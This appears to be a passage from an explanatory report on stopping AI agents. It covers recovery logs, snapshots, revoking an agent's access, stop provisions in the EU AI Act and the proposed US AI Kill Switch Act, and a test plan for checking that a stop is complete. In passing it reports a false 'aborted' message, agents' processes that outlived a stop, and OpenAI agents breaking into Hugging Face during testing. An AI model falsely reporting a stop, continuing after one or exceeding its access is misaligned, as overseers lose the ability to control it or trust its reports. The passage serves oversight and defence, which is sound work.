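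Recovery starts with the log. Joshi's harness records each action that could change something before the action starts, and records the result before showing it. If the harness crashes in between, the log contains an action with no result, and the model receives the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating". In the invoice job, this would prompt the agent to look in the Done folder before trying to move the thirteenth email again. The model receives the same message if the harness crashed before the logged action started. The check is then unnecessary, but this is a fairly safe mistake.

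Cutting the power can damage this record. Joshi's harness passes each entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so the log survives if the harness crashes but may lose its last entries if the power fails. Perez also warns that cutting the power can corrupt logs. Switching off the computer may still be right if nothing else works, but the user may have less information about what happened.

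A snapshot, a copy of the files from before the run, can remove many errors at once. If the agent has put twelve totals in the wrong column, the user can restore the earlier spreadsheet. But this also removes anything the user has typed there since the snapshot, which is a real risk when the agent works in the background. It also doesn't move twelve emails back out of the Done folder, so the spreadsheet and the mailbox would no longer match. A good undo would reverse the agent's steps in both programs and keep the user's own changes. Joshi gives no rules for this and says only that rewind and checkpoints fall outside his catalogue.

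Some effects cannot be undone. If the agent has emailed a supplier the wrong bank details, the user should phone the supplier in case it is about to make a payment.

The user should also be able to withdraw the agent's access. If an application approval stayed in force after the stop, a restarted agent would be able to return to the mailbox without asking. Perez notes that withdrawing a login works regardless of the model's output, because the program that uses the login is ordinary software. It may also be the only way to stop a cloud session that the user can't find. If the agent has its own login, the user can cancel it without signing out their phone and everything else that reads the same mailbox.

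The user then deals with the thirteenth invoice, corrects the column and approves the applications again before resetting the agent.

### What the law requires

Perez surveyed 40 instruments, including statutes, technical standards, international agreements and company policies, and found binding stopping provisions in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use it.

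Counting the 13 American state laws about companion chatbots as one entry would raise the share from 17.5% (seven of 40) to 25% (seven of 28). Perez includes enacted laws that aren't yet in force and warns that the survey probably isn't exhaustive.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an emergency stop. The provider of a high-risk system must build in a stop button or something similar that lets the person overseeing the system interrupt it, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The rule covers only high-risk systems, which probably include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that copies invoice totals.

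The act doesn't define a safe state. Perez argues that, for an AI agent, a safe state depends on which sites someone stopped and what they preserved at each step. The act requires companies to notify one another and the authorities about risks and incidents, but those duties don't include confirming that the system has stopped running. Confirmation matters because a message reporting a stop can be false, as Joshi's "aborted" message was.

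Two members of the US House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that a company would have to keep the ability to stop a model from processing requests, cut off users, disable individual capabilities or shut the model down. After an order, it would have to preserve the model and its operational records and confirm that it had carried out the measures. Officials could check through audits and inspections. Makers of ordinary desktop agents could usefully copy the confirmation requirement.

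The bill has little bearing on the invoice user, though. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. One possible trigger for an order is unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An order would also take effect on the vendor's side. Stopping the model's servers would leave a script running on the user's laptop, for the reason Perez gives in the table of sites.

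The bill wasn't law as of November 26, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The report also describes a gap in the bill, which excludes incidents during structured testing even though the Hugging Face break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

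In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. The first objection seems stronger, since a government order that takes hours can't prevent damage done in minutes. But a duty to build and maintain the controls could still help, because companies could use them without waiting for an order.

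### Testing whether a stop is complete

A vendor can test a stop with a dummy mailbox and a few harmless programs. The tests have to check what happened, because the message on the screen may be wrong. Several of these tests adapt Joshi's to a desktop.

1. Start a command that adds a numbered line to a file every second for 30 seconds, and press stop after four. The file should stop growing almost at once.
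2. Have the agent start two helpers, each running a similar command, and press stop. Both files should stop growing, and the record should show who stopped the helpers.
3. Schedule a task for ten minutes later, queue a typed message and press stop. Neither should start any work.
4. Press stop, then restart the harness, and later the whole computer. The agent should stay stopped until a person resets it.
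5. Press stop during a cloud session. The server's own records should show that the session has ended, and its old login should no longer work.
6. Give the agent five dummy invoices to copy and move to the Done folder. Stop it at a different point in each run, then reset it and let it finish. The spreadsheet should always end with five correct rows, and the Done folder with five emails.

The invoice test has ten steps, two for each of five invoices. The user could press stop before the first step or after any of the ten, so testing all of these points takes only 11 runs. Further runs should interrupt a step partway through.

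Joshi also recommends stopping the agent before it sends a request, while a reply is arriving and while it waits to retry. To check that no request followed the stop, a tester should number the events in order rather than rely on timestamps, because a request in the same millisecond as the stop may appear to come after it.

In 15 of Joshi's 88 one-shot runs, programs that the agent's tools had started were still running one second after the harness exited, and he didn't measure how long they lasted. The tester should therefore watch the file tests for at least the full 30 seconds, and the schedule test until well after the task was due.
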